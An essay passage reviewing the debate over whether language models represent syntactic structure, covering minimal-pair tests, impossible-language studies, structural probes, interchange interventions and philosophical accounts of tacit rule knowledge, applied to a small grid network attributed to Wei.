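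Futrell and Mahowald point out that a model that looks only at the last three words cannot pass this test, and that a model with a longer window fails when enough words separate the noun from the verb. But a finite-state machine can pass, so passing rules out one shortcut without showing any power beyond the regular languages. Shortcuts also work on some other tests. For example, a model that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs.

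Kabir Ahuja and colleagues provided better evidence in 2025 because they controlled the training data. They trained networks on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". In such text, the verb agrees with both its subject and the noun just before it, so the data fit either rule of agreement equally well. When subjects and verbs were further apart, the networks made the verb agree with its subject. They had therefore carried whole phrases over to a position where those phrases had never appeared in training. Wei's network for English sentences failed to do this with its own modified subjects.

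### Can a statistical model contain a grammar?

In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call these models "useless for linguistics" because the models estimate probabilities for strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They regard Andrey Markov's 1913 analysis of how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as a forerunner of the models. They add that children acquire grammar from little input, while models need enormous amounts of text and power.

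In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". According to this reasoning, models do not capture language because language depends on structure, while models learn from the statistics of strings, which are not enough to describe language. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings. Children learn from sound, but nobody infers that they can represent only sounds.

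A system can also use probabilities and still be hierarchical. One could attach probabilities to the rules of Wei's arithmetic grammar, so that E becomes E + T 30% of the time and T the other 70%. The grammar would give every expression a probability and still assign it the same tree. Linguists have used such probabilistic grammars for decades.

This answers the claim that language models cannot in principle have grammatical structure. It does not show that they have it, which Futrell and Mahowald treat as an empirical question. The objection about training is separate because it concerns how a system acquires an ability, not whether it has it. Futrell and Mahowald also note that linguists often train their own small models, for about 36 cents in electricity.

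Elliot Murphy, Paolo Morosi and two colleagues raise a different objection in their commentary. They argue that networks with enough capacity and data can approximate almost any pattern, so a good imitation of language would reveal little about how language works. Futrell and Mahowald had argued in the target article that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems that solve it will tend to resemble each other. Their argument is a reason to look for a grammar inside the models, but researchers can only establish whether one is there by examining the models' internals.

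### Impossible sentences

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) examined another weakness of minimal pairs in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. If the two sentences differ only in grammar, a drop in probability has only one possible cause. The researchers compare this to testing for salt by watching people's faces. If excess salt is the only thing ever wrong with the food, every look of disgust will coincide with it, even though too much oregano could produce the same look.

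They therefore varied the fault, writing 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and four variants of each. For every sentence they measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and compared the increase from one variant to another. They tested eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: Pythia-1B (2023), Mistral 7B (2023), two versions of Gemma (2024), two versions of Qwen 2.5 (2024), a distilled DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and Olmo 3.1 32B (2025).

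| Variant | Example | Increase in surprisal, compared with the ungrammatical variant |
|---|---|---|
| Less common phrase | cold beer | Smaller in all eight models |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | – |
| Odd in practice | cold tears | No significant difference in seven models, larger in one |
| Odd in meaning | cold laptops | Larger in all eight models |

Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities are not a reliable guide to grammaticality. The result supports this, although the ungrammatical sentences all had the same fault, a noun and adjective in the wrong order. But it does not show that the models fail to distinguish bad grammar from odd meaning, because they could represent the two separately and still combine them in one probability. Even a perfect model of English text would give "a glass of cold laptops" a tiny probability, because almost nobody writes it, and a speaker with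 a perfect knowledge of grammar would find the phrase just as surprising.

The two sides also disagree less here than the title suggests. Both Futrell and Mahowald and Leivada and colleagues start from the premise that probability reflects other things besides grammar, and Leivada and colleagues accept that models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed sentences "to a good degree".

### Impossible languages

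In the study by Leivada and colleagues, an "impossible" sentence is one that breaks the rules of English. "Water cold" is impossible in that sense, although Spanish normally puts the adjective after the noun. Much of this debate uses the word in a stronger sense. Bolhuis and colleagues are concerned with languages whose rules no human language uses, such as rules that depend on counting words. They argue that people's brains treat such languages differently and that language models do not.

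In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, which they called impossible languages. In one, the ending of a verb appeared four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". In others, the researchers reversed or shuffled words. They reported that the models learned English more efficiently than the altered versions.

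Bowers and Mitchell (2025) disagree, arguing in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the harder impossible ones are simply more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version in the 2024 study was harder than English. Tim Hunter had raised a separate problem. The delayed verb ending follows a counting rule and is also separated from its verb, which never happens with ordinary English verb endings, so the comparison cannot show which difference made the language harder.

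Later studies have had mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-2 usually learned real languages better than impossible ones, but that an impossible version of Italian was slightly more predictable than real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite two further studies in which models did about equally well on normal and reversed English.

However, reversed English is a poor test of whether a system uses structure. Reversing the right-hand side of every rule in a context-free grammar produces a grammar that generates the reversed strings, with trees that mirror the originals. Reversal therefore changes the order of the phrases but keeps all the nesting. A model that learned English and reversed English equally well might be using the trees in both. It would differ from people, but Wei's criteria do not require a system to fail on languages that people cannot learn.

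People's behaviour does not always differ between the two kinds of language either. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real and impossible rules of Italian. The participants learned both to a similar level and at a similar rate. The difference that Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise appeared in brain scans, in a network that includes Broca's area, and not in the participants' answers.

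### Asking models about grammar

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical or what its structure is. Gašper Beguš and colleagues gave 120 complex sentences to several versions of ChatGPT and to Llama 3.1 (2024), according to Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley. The models had to analyse each sentence, decide whether it had a certain linguistic property and draw a diagram of it. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did far better than the others and could produce correct syntactic trees.

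Murphy, Leivada and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in their 2025 paper *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They questioned o3-mini-high, a version of an OpenAI model released that January, and found that it could count letters in a word but failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. In one prompt, they introduced "glart" as a word for both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical.

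Futrell and Mahowald write that even as professional linguists they were unsure how to answer. They put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended. It added that the answer would change if the new verb arranged its subject and object differently from "please". One prompt is not a systematic test, and Futrell and Mahowald do not present it as one, but it is a reason not to assume that later models fail as those of early 2025 did.

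A more basic problem is that knowing a grammar and being able to describe it are different abilities. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about grammar. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, seem to show the same gap. Their probabilities distinguish the sentences of a minimal pair, but they appear unable to answer questions about which one is grammatical. Conversely, a model could learn from linguistics textbooks how to draw syntax trees without using trees when it writes.

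Some reported failures come from tasks that test something other than syntax. In their commentary, Murphy and Morosi's group say that models accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical. But Leivada and colleagues describe the same string as a model's answer in a decoding task, where it had to recover "He resigned his job without any warning" from a version with numbers in place of some letters. The answer shows that the model failed to decode the sentence, and it would be weak evidence about syntax even if the model had also called it grammatical.

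Most of these tests use English. Karakaş (2026), in *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?*, tested models on 100 Turkish sentences like "Ali saw that Fatma watched self", where "self" can refer to either person. A Turkish model based on Llama 2 (2023) gave a higher probability to the nearer person, here Fatma, in about 70% of cases. OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) was instead asked to choose, and it picked each person about equally often. Neither result is a grammatical error, since Turkish allows both readings, and the difference between the models may come partly from the difference in method.

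### Reading trees from a model's states

A probe looks for grammar in the model's internal vectors instead of in its answers to questions. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the best-known probe for syntax, the structural probe, in 2019. It looks for a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog that barked chased the cat", one link connects "dog" and "chased", although they are three words apart. "Barked" and "chased" are adjacent, but they are two links apart because the path between them goes through "dog".

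The probe tries to turn these path lengths into distances between vectors. For each word, the model has a vector h. The probe multiplies all of them by the same matrix B, which it adjusts until the following holds as closely as possible for every pair of words i and j:

```
‖ B · ( h(i) − h(j) ) ‖²  ≈  number of links between word i and word j
```

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the two transformed vectors. Hewitt and Manning fitted B on sentences with known trees, then applied it to new sentences. Joining the words with the smallest distances gives a predicted tree. For BERT, the 2018 model that Wei also used, the predicted trees contained about 80% of the correct links, compared with about 60% for vectors from an untrained network.

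A high score is ambiguous because the probe is also a trained model. It may have found a tree in the vectors, or it may have learned to work one out from information about the individual words. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to tell these apart, also in 2019. In their control tasks, the researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be 17 and "cat" always 4. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them during its own training.

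Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When they compared probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, simple linear probes did about as well as more flexible ones on the real task. The flexible probes were much better at learning the control task's random labels, so their success on the real task was weaker evidence about the language model.

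Murphy and Morosi's group raise a different objection to results based on dependency trees. They think that links between words are a by-product of phrase structure and that dependency grammar is an inadequate theory of syntax, so in their view even a perfect structural probe would find the wrong kind of tree.

### Grammaticality without probability

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether models hold information about grammar that their probabilities obscure. They took 50,000 sentences from news text and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. An automatic check suggested that about 94% of the damaged copies were ungrammatical. They then trained a linear probe to tell originals from damaged copies using the model's vector at the last token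 of each sentence.

They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or collected, in which the errors are much subtler. The six models were two versions each of OLMo (2024 and 2025), Llama 3 (2024) and Gemma 2 (2024). On the English tests, the probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. The probabilities were better at distinguishing plausible from implausible grammatical sentences. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes bad grammar from odd meaning. The results of Leivada and colleagues had left open whether they did.

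The probes also worked in languages they had not been trained on. The following scores for Gemma 2 9B give the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Language | Probability | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
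| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

On Dutch minimal pairs, probability was right 86% of the time and the probe 84%, so the probe was not better in every comparison. A score of 0.67 also means many errors.

The transfer between languages also helps with the problem that control tasks address. A probe trained on damaged English sentences cannot have learned Japanese grammar, so whatever it detects in Japanese sentences must come from the language model. However, the probe gives only one score per sentence, which, like the corner cell of Wei's grid, indicates only whether the sentence belongs to the language. The study shows that the models separate grammaticality from likelihood to some extent, but not that they group words into phrases.

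### Changing what the model represents

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and observe the output to test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Raphaël Millière explains the most precise version, the interchange intervention, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article.

Suppose a researcher suspects that part of a model's state stores whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinets", where it should predict "is", and on "The keys to the cabinets", where it should predict "are". The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the suspected part with the corresponding part from the second. If this part stores the subject's number, the model should now predict "are". Copying the part from "The key to the cabinet" instead should change nothing, because that subject is also singular.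 If the output changes as predicted across many sentences, the model uses this information as the grammatical rule requires. None of Wei's disturbances of the grid was targeted in this way.

Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald used interventions in 2025 to study filler-gap sentences. In "What did the engineers build?", the filler is "what", and the gap is the place after "build" where the object would normally be. The same relation occurs in the cleft sentence "It was a bridge that the engineers built". The researchers reported that related filler-gap constructions share structure inside language models. If each construction had its own separate pattern, transferring a state from one to another should have no systematic effect.

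Katherine Howitt and Jeffrey Lidz doubt that the shared structure is very abstract. In their commentary, they argue that the result depends on constructions that look alike on the surface. Speakers apply the same restrictions to sentences that look quite different. They reject both "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need." In both, the gap is inside an island, a phrase that fillers cannot leave.

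In 2024, Howitt and colleagues tested whether a model would extend what it learned about islands from one construction to another. After training on grammatical clefts, the model correctly rejected clefts with a gap inside an island, but it became worse at rejecting such gaps in "easy to" sentences. This is hard to reconcile with one general rule for all filler-gap sentences, although the model could still share structure among the more similar ones. One could test this by finding the relevant state in questions and copying it into "easy to" sentences, where no question word marks the filler.

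Interventions have a problem similar to the one that control tasks address in probes. If the mapping between a model's states and an algorithm's steps is complicated enough, we could describe almost any network as carrying out almost any algorithm. Millière suggests allowing only simple mappings and requiring them to predict what happens with new kinds of input. Futrell and Mahowald agree that an overly flexible method can find structure that is not there.

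### The three criteria applied to language models

None of these studies shows that a language model has more expressive power than a finite-state machine, which could also handle agreement across a distance and embedded clauses up to a fixed depth. The argument that statistical models cannot have a recursive grammar fails, but its failure does not show that they have one. A convincing test would need deeply nested strings, both legal and illegal, as would a test of Wei's grid.

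The evidence for systematic productivity is better but uneven. The networks of Ahuja and colleagues extended agreement to arrangements absent from their training, and they followed the rule based on phrases rather than the one based on word order. The largest models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell which sentence structures are new to them. In the work on islands, a model extended one restriction correctly but lost another. Futrell and Mahowald themselves accept that models' representations do not always generalise as people's do.

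Internal organisation has the most direct support. Probes recover most of a dependency tree, and interventions show that models use some grammatical information when they predict words. This organisation arose spontaneously in Wei's sense, since the models learned to predict text without being given trees. The organisation is incomplete, and most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading ones.

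The parties dispute some of the facts, especially about impossible languages and filler-gap sentences, but they disagree more about what would show that a model processes syntax. Bolhuis and colleagues require the mechanism they attribute to the human mind, while Lupyan considers it unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, defines language as everything people say and write, so for him a model that produces good text needs no deep structure. Better measurements would not resolve this disagreement. If a probe recovered every dependency link in every sentence, and interventions showed that the model used them all, the model would meet Wei's criterion of internal organisation. Murphy and Morosi's group could still reply that the model had no phrases, and Borchmann could reply that it did not need them.

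## How closely must internal states match a grammar?

Wei's main network has a correlation of 0.71 with the CKY chart, but that number alone doesn't determine whether the match is close enough. Setting a threshold would not help much, because any threshold would admit some systems that lack the structure and exclude some that have it. For example, cells that only compare their two end tokens can match the chart for a flat expression perfectly, while a bracket counter that stores its count in scrambled form may have a correlation near zero. The kind of match matters more than the degree, and philosophers have argued for decades about which kind is right, first for people and later for computers.

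### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, an old-fashioned one that relies on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The grammars are weakly equivalent, or "extensionally equivalent" in Quine's terms, and the boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys' speech, because fitting requires only a true description. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because guiding is "a matter of cause and effect", and for Quine it requires that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides it, because these speakers learned neither grammar.

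The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives an example of behavior that fits rules without being guided by them. Complicated equations describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist doesn't need to know them to stay upright.

Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed that speakers follow rules they may be unable to state. If so, one of two weakly equivalent grammars could be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could decide between them. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is correct would not help, because linguists still lack a test that would give the question a meaning. The evidence would have to come from something speakers do besides accepting and rejecting strings, such as drawing certain inferences.

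Such evidence is easy to find when people do arithmetic, because a person's answer to 2 + 3 × 4 shows how they grouped the terms. Wei's network only classifies strings as legal or illegal, so any difference between the two grammars would have to appear in its internal states.

Chomsky replied that linguists, like other scientists whose data fit more than one theory, can look for more data. He thinks that all children start with the same inborn capacity for language, so even facts about Japanese can help to decide between two grammars of English. He also rejected the comparison with physical laws, which a falling stone obeys without computing anything. Slezak (2007) recounts in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’* that Chomsky instead compared the speaker to a rocket that computes its course from internal representations of the planets and of its own position and velocity.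 On this view, a grammar states "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet", and it would be pointless to guess at the mechanisms while so little is known about the brain.

King (2019) writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that this reply is generally thought to have succeeded, but disagrees. Chomsky was surely right that evidence can go beyond judgements of well-formedness. But his reply is incomplete, because two weakly equivalent grammars may both state conditions that a mechanism meets, so something further about the mechanism has to make one of them the right grammar.

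### One ability or a hundred

In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed what that something could be, using a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, which makes 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald. A philosophy blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), sets out three theories that give all 100 sentences the same meanings:

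| Theory | Axioms | What a speaker loses with one axiom |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sentences | 100 | One sentence |
| Names, predicates and a rule for combining them | 10 + 10 + 1 | Ten sentences for a name or predicate, all 100 for the rule |
| Names, and predicates with the rule built in | 10 + 10 | Ten sentences |

All three theories fit the speech of someone who understands the whole language. Evans suggested that speakers tacitly know a theory if they have a separate disposition for each of its axioms. Martin Davies developed this idea. As Heal (1994) summarises the result, each proposition of the theory must have a separate element inside the person that plays a causal role. The structure of the theory then mirrors the causal structure of the speaker's ability.

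This means observation can help answer Quine's question. Suppose that after an injury a speaker no longer understands "Fa". If a single element dealt with "a" in all sentences and the injury destroyed it, the speaker will also no longer understand the other nine sentences with "a". If the speaker had learned the sentences as a list, they may well still understand those nine. The two kinds of speaker also differ in how they learn an eleventh name. Speakers with shared elements who pick it up from one sentence with a familiar predicate can immediately understand nine more sentences, but speakers with a list have to learn all ten.

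The theories with 21 and 20 axioms are harder to tell apart. Their difference in size is the 5% in the title of Davies's 1987 paper, *Tacit knowledge and semantic theory: can a 5% difference matter?* Davies distinguishes them by how speakers would revise what they have learned. Suppose speakers discovered they had misunderstood what it means to combine a name with a predicate. If they had a separate rule for combining them, one correction would change how they understand all 100 sentences. Without that rule, they would have to correct the ten predicates one by one.

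Revision also matters because patterns of loss can be misleading. Davies imagines a speaker who stores the 100 meanings as a list, in a 10 by 10 array of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the supply fails along one row, the speaker loses every sentence with a certain name, as though a single axiom about that name had been lost, although the speaker never had one. The pattern comes from the supply lines, which are not sensitive to the information in the cells. The blog post raises the objection that someone might invent a similar story about revision, and Davies's approach does seem open to it. No single pattern of change can establish a speaker's internal structure, but several together can make one structure much more likely than another.

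Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Wright (1986) illustrates why with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but may also warn the family or take small doses to build up resistance, while the rat can only avoid it. A speaker's tacit grasp of an axiom resembles the rat's state because it serves only speaking and understanding. The blog post concludes that this grasp is not knowledge at all. That may be so, but Wei's criterion concerns how a system is organised, and for that purpose the causal structure is enough.

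### Rules of a language and rules in the head

In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, Devitt (2003) questions whether grammars describe minds. He distinguishes structure rules, which define the products of an ability, from processing rules, which govern how a person or machine makes them. The rule that bishops move diagonally is a structure rule of chess. Players must keep to it, but they need not infer "this moves diagonally" from "this is a bishop". The contrast is clearer in a machine that proves theorems in formal logic. One set of rules defines its well-formed formulas, another takes it from one formula to the next, and no rule belongs to both sets.

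Devitt's best example is the bee. A bee that has found food dances on the honeycomb, and part of the dance is a waggling run whose angle to the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. Biologists had worked out this structure rule long before Devitt wrote, but they still did not know how a bee produces the right angle. The bee may not calculate angles at all, but something inside it must make its dances conform to the rule. Devitt calls this "respecting" the rule.

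Devitt argues that a grammar is likewise a theory of sentences, and that all it establishes about speakers is that their processing respects its rules. This claim is minimal but still substantive, since it takes a remarkable mechanism to respect the rules of a human language. Showing that speakers also have the rules in their heads would require separate psychological evidence. Devitt still thinks the study of sentences has to come first, just as nobody could have investigated how bees produce their dances without knowing what the dances indicate.

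The counter for bracketed arithmetic is a clear case of respecting a grammar without containing it. Under its processing rules, it adds one, subtracts one or flips a switch, and none of those rules refers to an expression, a term or a factor. Its verdicts still respect both the usual grammar and the exchanged one.

Slezak objects that Devitt presents Chomsky's own position as an alternative to it. Chomsky's "abstract conditions" already amount to Devitt's requirement of respect, and Chomsky is willing to say that a brain represents whatever rules it embodies. On this reading, the two disagree only about words. That may be fair to Chomsky, but the distinction matters for a network. Kosaraju's array and the counter both respect the arithmetic grammar, but only the array has parts that correspond to the grammar's categories and rules. Describing both as representing the grammar obscures the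 difference that Wei's criterion of internal organisation is supposed to capture.

### When a match is too easy to find

Evans and Davies require a mapping between the parts of a theory and the causal parts of a speaker. But if the mapping can be chosen freely, a match can be found for almost anything. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state machine that takes no input. In his argument, even a rock implements a machine that switches between states A and B every minute for seven minutes. The rock's surroundings keep changing it, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. We can therefore call all its states during the odd minutes "A" and all its states during the even minutes "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine does.

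In 1990, John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must share the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Putnam was attacking the view that mental states are computational states, and Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer. The same reasoning would make the rock a parser, since one could label its successive states as the stages of filling in a chart for id + id × id, with an E for the whole string at the end.

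David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation also includes what the system would have done in other circumstances. A parser that accepts id + id × id would have rejected id + × id. The labels on the rock cover only the states it went through, so they don't specify how it would have handled the other string.

But Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial that can be set to different positions at the start. For any finite-state machine without input, one can then label each combination of time and dial position so that all the conditionals are true. Chalmers therefore added a requirement that rocks do not meet by accident. If the states of a computation have several components, each component must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A system that implements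 CKY, for example, would need a separate part for the "id × id" entry, and changing that entry would have to change the entry for the whole string according to the grammar.

Interchange interventions test conditionals of this kind in neural networks. These tests require a translation between the network's states and the variables of the algorithm it is being compared with. In 2025 Denis Sutter and three colleagues proved that, if the translation can be any function, a suitable one exists for any network and any algorithm under certain assumptions. The main assumption is that the network's states keep different inputs distinct.

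They also showed this in practice with untrained language models, whose weights were random. These models cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Yet when the translations were flexible enough, 100% of the interventions had the effect that the algorithm predicted. The match came from the translation, which the researchers had trained, rather than from the models. Chalmers's appeal to conditionals is therefore not enough for networks either, unless it comes with a limit on how one may divide a state into parts.

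Most researchers limit the complexity of a translation by allowing only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes networks store information linearly. If the assumption is wrong, the method will miss structure, just as a simple correlation misses the count in a scrambled counter. Without the assumption, researchers have no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity. Comparing the network with an untrained one, as researchers also do for probes, is still a useful check.

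The same problem could affect the grid. If different strings leave even slightly different numbers on it, a flexible translation could identify the string from those numbers and fill in the chart itself. This would work with an untrained grid too. Wei gives this weakness of probes as a reason for studying a small system, and avoids it by using hardly any translation. The comparison takes the first number in each cell as the E mark for that cell's span, with no adjustable parameters. The mapping therefore did not produce the correlation of 0.71, but a mapping this rigid could easily miss a chart that the network stores in some other form.

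### A physical prototype of CKY

Wei does not expect a perfect match. In Wei's view, linguists rarely separate two meanings of "syntax". One is a mathematical object, such as a grammar or the CKY algorithm, which makes no errors, has unlimited capacity and does not depend on any material. The other is a physical process, such as the one in people's heads, which has limits and makes mistakes. Wei places the grid in the second group and calls it a "physical prototype" of CKY, meaning that it does the same job but differs from the algorithm in form by a measurable distance. Wei considers that distance information about the physical substrate, not approximation error.

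The distinction between the two meanings is sound, but philosophers of linguistics have often drawn it before. Jerrold Katz held that linguists study abstract objects outside space and time, while Devitt argues against him that they study physical sentences. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance also separates an idealised system from the activity of real speakers.

The grid is an odd example of the physical side, because it is a simulation. Its rule is a formula, and Wei's demonstration runs it in a web browser on any visitor's computer, so the grid is as independent of its physical material as CKY is. Mathematicians study continuous functions and prove theorems about systems that return to a stable state after a disturbance, so continuity and self-repair are not, as Wei claims, properties that no mathematical object can have. Wei also lists limited precision, but that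 comes from the computer, and a computer that runs CKY has limits too. Both are computations, and the real difference is that CKY fills in entries by trying combinations, while the grid keeps adjusting numbers until they settle.

Wei thinks that "prototype" adds something to the claim that the grid approximates CKY, because the grid has self-repair and redundancy, and an approximation would have neither. Self-repair is weak evidence, since any process that keeps recomputing its states from a constant supply of tokens will repair itself.

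Redundancy is a better argument, although Wei overstates it by saying that CKY has none. With a grammar in Chomsky normal form, the parse tree for a string of n tokens uses 2n − 1 cells of the chart. For a legal arithmetic expression of 11 tokens, that is 21 of the 66 cells, and blanking the other 45 would not change the result. But all 21 are needed, because the grammar allows only one tree. If a random 30% of the cells went blank, the chance that all 21 stayed intact would be 0.7²¹, or about 1 in 1,800. The algorithm would then reject almost every legal string of this length, whereas Wei's network was still right 98.7% of the time with 30% of its cells frozen.

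The network is therefore not running a slightly noisy version of CKY. This result also weakens the case for naming the network after CKY. If its judgments withstand losses that would ruin a CKY chart, they probably depend less on a chart than the name suggests.

The claim that the two are aligned in function is also unclear. The function could be just to separate legal strings from illegal ones, but the counter does this perfectly, so it would be as good a prototype of CKY as the grid. If the function includes marking the right spans, the correlation measures how well the grid does this, and "prototype" means little more than "approximation".

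The term would add something if the distance from CKY carried information about the substrate. Real gases, for example, deviate from the ideal gas law by amounts that depend on the size of their molecules and the strength of the attraction between them, so physicists can learn about the molecules from the deviations. Wei has no comparable theory of the grid, and the measurements suggest that the distance also depends on other things. It varied between networks of the same design trained on the same task, and it was much larger on other languages. To isolate the substrate's effect, one could change a single feature, such as the number of values per cell, train many networks of each type and see whether the distance shifted predictably.

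Wei similarly compares the grid to a crystal, which forms whenever the conditions are right, instead of a clock, in which every gear has its own job. On this view, it might be more fruitful to ask which conditions produce this kind of order than what each cell does. That is a reasonable research programme, but until someone carries it out, "physical prototype" is mainly a name for a partial match that nobody has explained.

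### Grammar as a real pattern

Daniel Dennett offered a way to judge partial matches in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, even if the description gets some details wrong. One of his examples is the glider in the Game of Life, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be after a thousand steps without applying the game's rules to any cell. The prediction fails if the glider hits something on the way, but it saves enough work to be well worth using. James Ladyman and Don Ross later added that a real pattern must support predictions about new cases.

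Futrell and Mahowald think that linguists have found many of the most important real patterns in language, and that these patterns help to explain both brains and language models. A model can have such structure without containing discrete symbols or agreeing with one particular theory of syntax. It can embed the structure in a continuous geometry and still get some sentences wrong. They contrast this view with a pessimism they find in AI research, and quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

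Two of the commentaries on their original article, they say, bear on which of a model's representations are real. One is by Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman; Nefdt has argued that languages themselves are real patterns. The other is by Raphaël Millière, who calls the original article's position "a compelling middle path". Dennett's approach counts against complicated mappings between a model's states and a grammar, because describing such a mapping takes up whatever length the pattern saves. The labels that turn a rock into a parser, for example, are as long as the list of states they describe, so they save nothing. This gives researchers a reason to prefer simple mappings without assuming that networks store information linearly. They still have to choose a language for the descriptions, and that choice affects how long each description is.

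Dennett also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that no further fact determines which is the real one. Quine would have accepted this, but for Chomsky it is a serious concession, because two weakly equivalent grammars might then describe a speaker equally well, and neither would be the grammar in the speaker's mind.

### The grid by each standard

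The main network's outputs for flat expressions fit the usual grammar and the exchanged one equally well. By Quine's strict standard neither grammar guides it, because it cannot state a rule, and it has no other behaviour that might favour one of them. Researchers could add such behaviour by retraining it to identify which operation comes last. In id + id × id, this is the addition under the usual grammar and the multiplication under the exchanged one. The two versions of the task are symmetric, so a network that favours neither grammar should on average need equally many examples for both. If the main network learned the usual version faster, this would suggest that it already had internal elements that grouped tokens as the usual grammar does. Evans and Davies would count that as evidence about which grammar the network's structure mirrors.

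Their approach also gives a fairly definite result for nesting. The grammar has only one rule for brackets, F → ( E ). An internal element corresponding to this rule would handle both pairs of brackets in ((id)) the same way. The main network accepts (id) and rejects ((id)), so it has no such element. The network trained on extra nested strings seems more likely to have one, because it accepted pure nests up to six levels deeper than any in its training. A shared element would produce this pattern, but there were too few test strings to establish that the network has one.

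Patterns of loss would be harder to interpret in Wei's grid. Every token goes to a whole row and a whole column, so cutting off one token would disable that row and column whatever the network had learned. The pattern of loss would reflect the wiring, as it does when the nutrients fail in Davies's similar array of memory cells.

On Devitt's view, the main network does not respect the full arithmetic grammar, because it gets ((id)) wrong even though it has enough time and memory. At most it respects the rules for flat expressions and a single level of brackets. Biologists knew the rule of the bees' dance but not the process behind it. With the grid, we know the process completely, including all 18,658 parameters, but we lack an account of how it leads to verdicts that respect the grammar as far as they do.

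Chalmers's conditions require separate parts that affect one another as the algorithm specifies. The grid's layout suggests an obvious candidate cell for each entry in the chart, but Wei's disturbances were too coarse to show whether changing one of these cells has the effect it should under CKY. By this standard, we don't yet know whether the grid implements any part of the algorithm.

Dennett's measure can make use of a correlation without a threshold. If two quantities are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, knowing one of them shortens the description of the other by this many bits per value:

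```
saving = −½ · log₂( 1 − r² )
```

The saving is about half a bit for r = 0.71 and about 0.04 bits for r = 0.22. These figures are only a rough guide because the numbers on the grid are not normally distributed, but they suggest that the chart describes something real about the arithmetic network and very little about the other three.

A pattern must also be compared with simpler ones. For legal flat expressions, the end-token rule saves as many bits as the chart on and above the diagonal, and it is much shorter to state than a grammar and a parsing algorithm, so it is the better description there. The chart would be better if it described the grid more accurately than the rule on nested strings, where the two disagree. The network with extra nested training is the obvious one to test.
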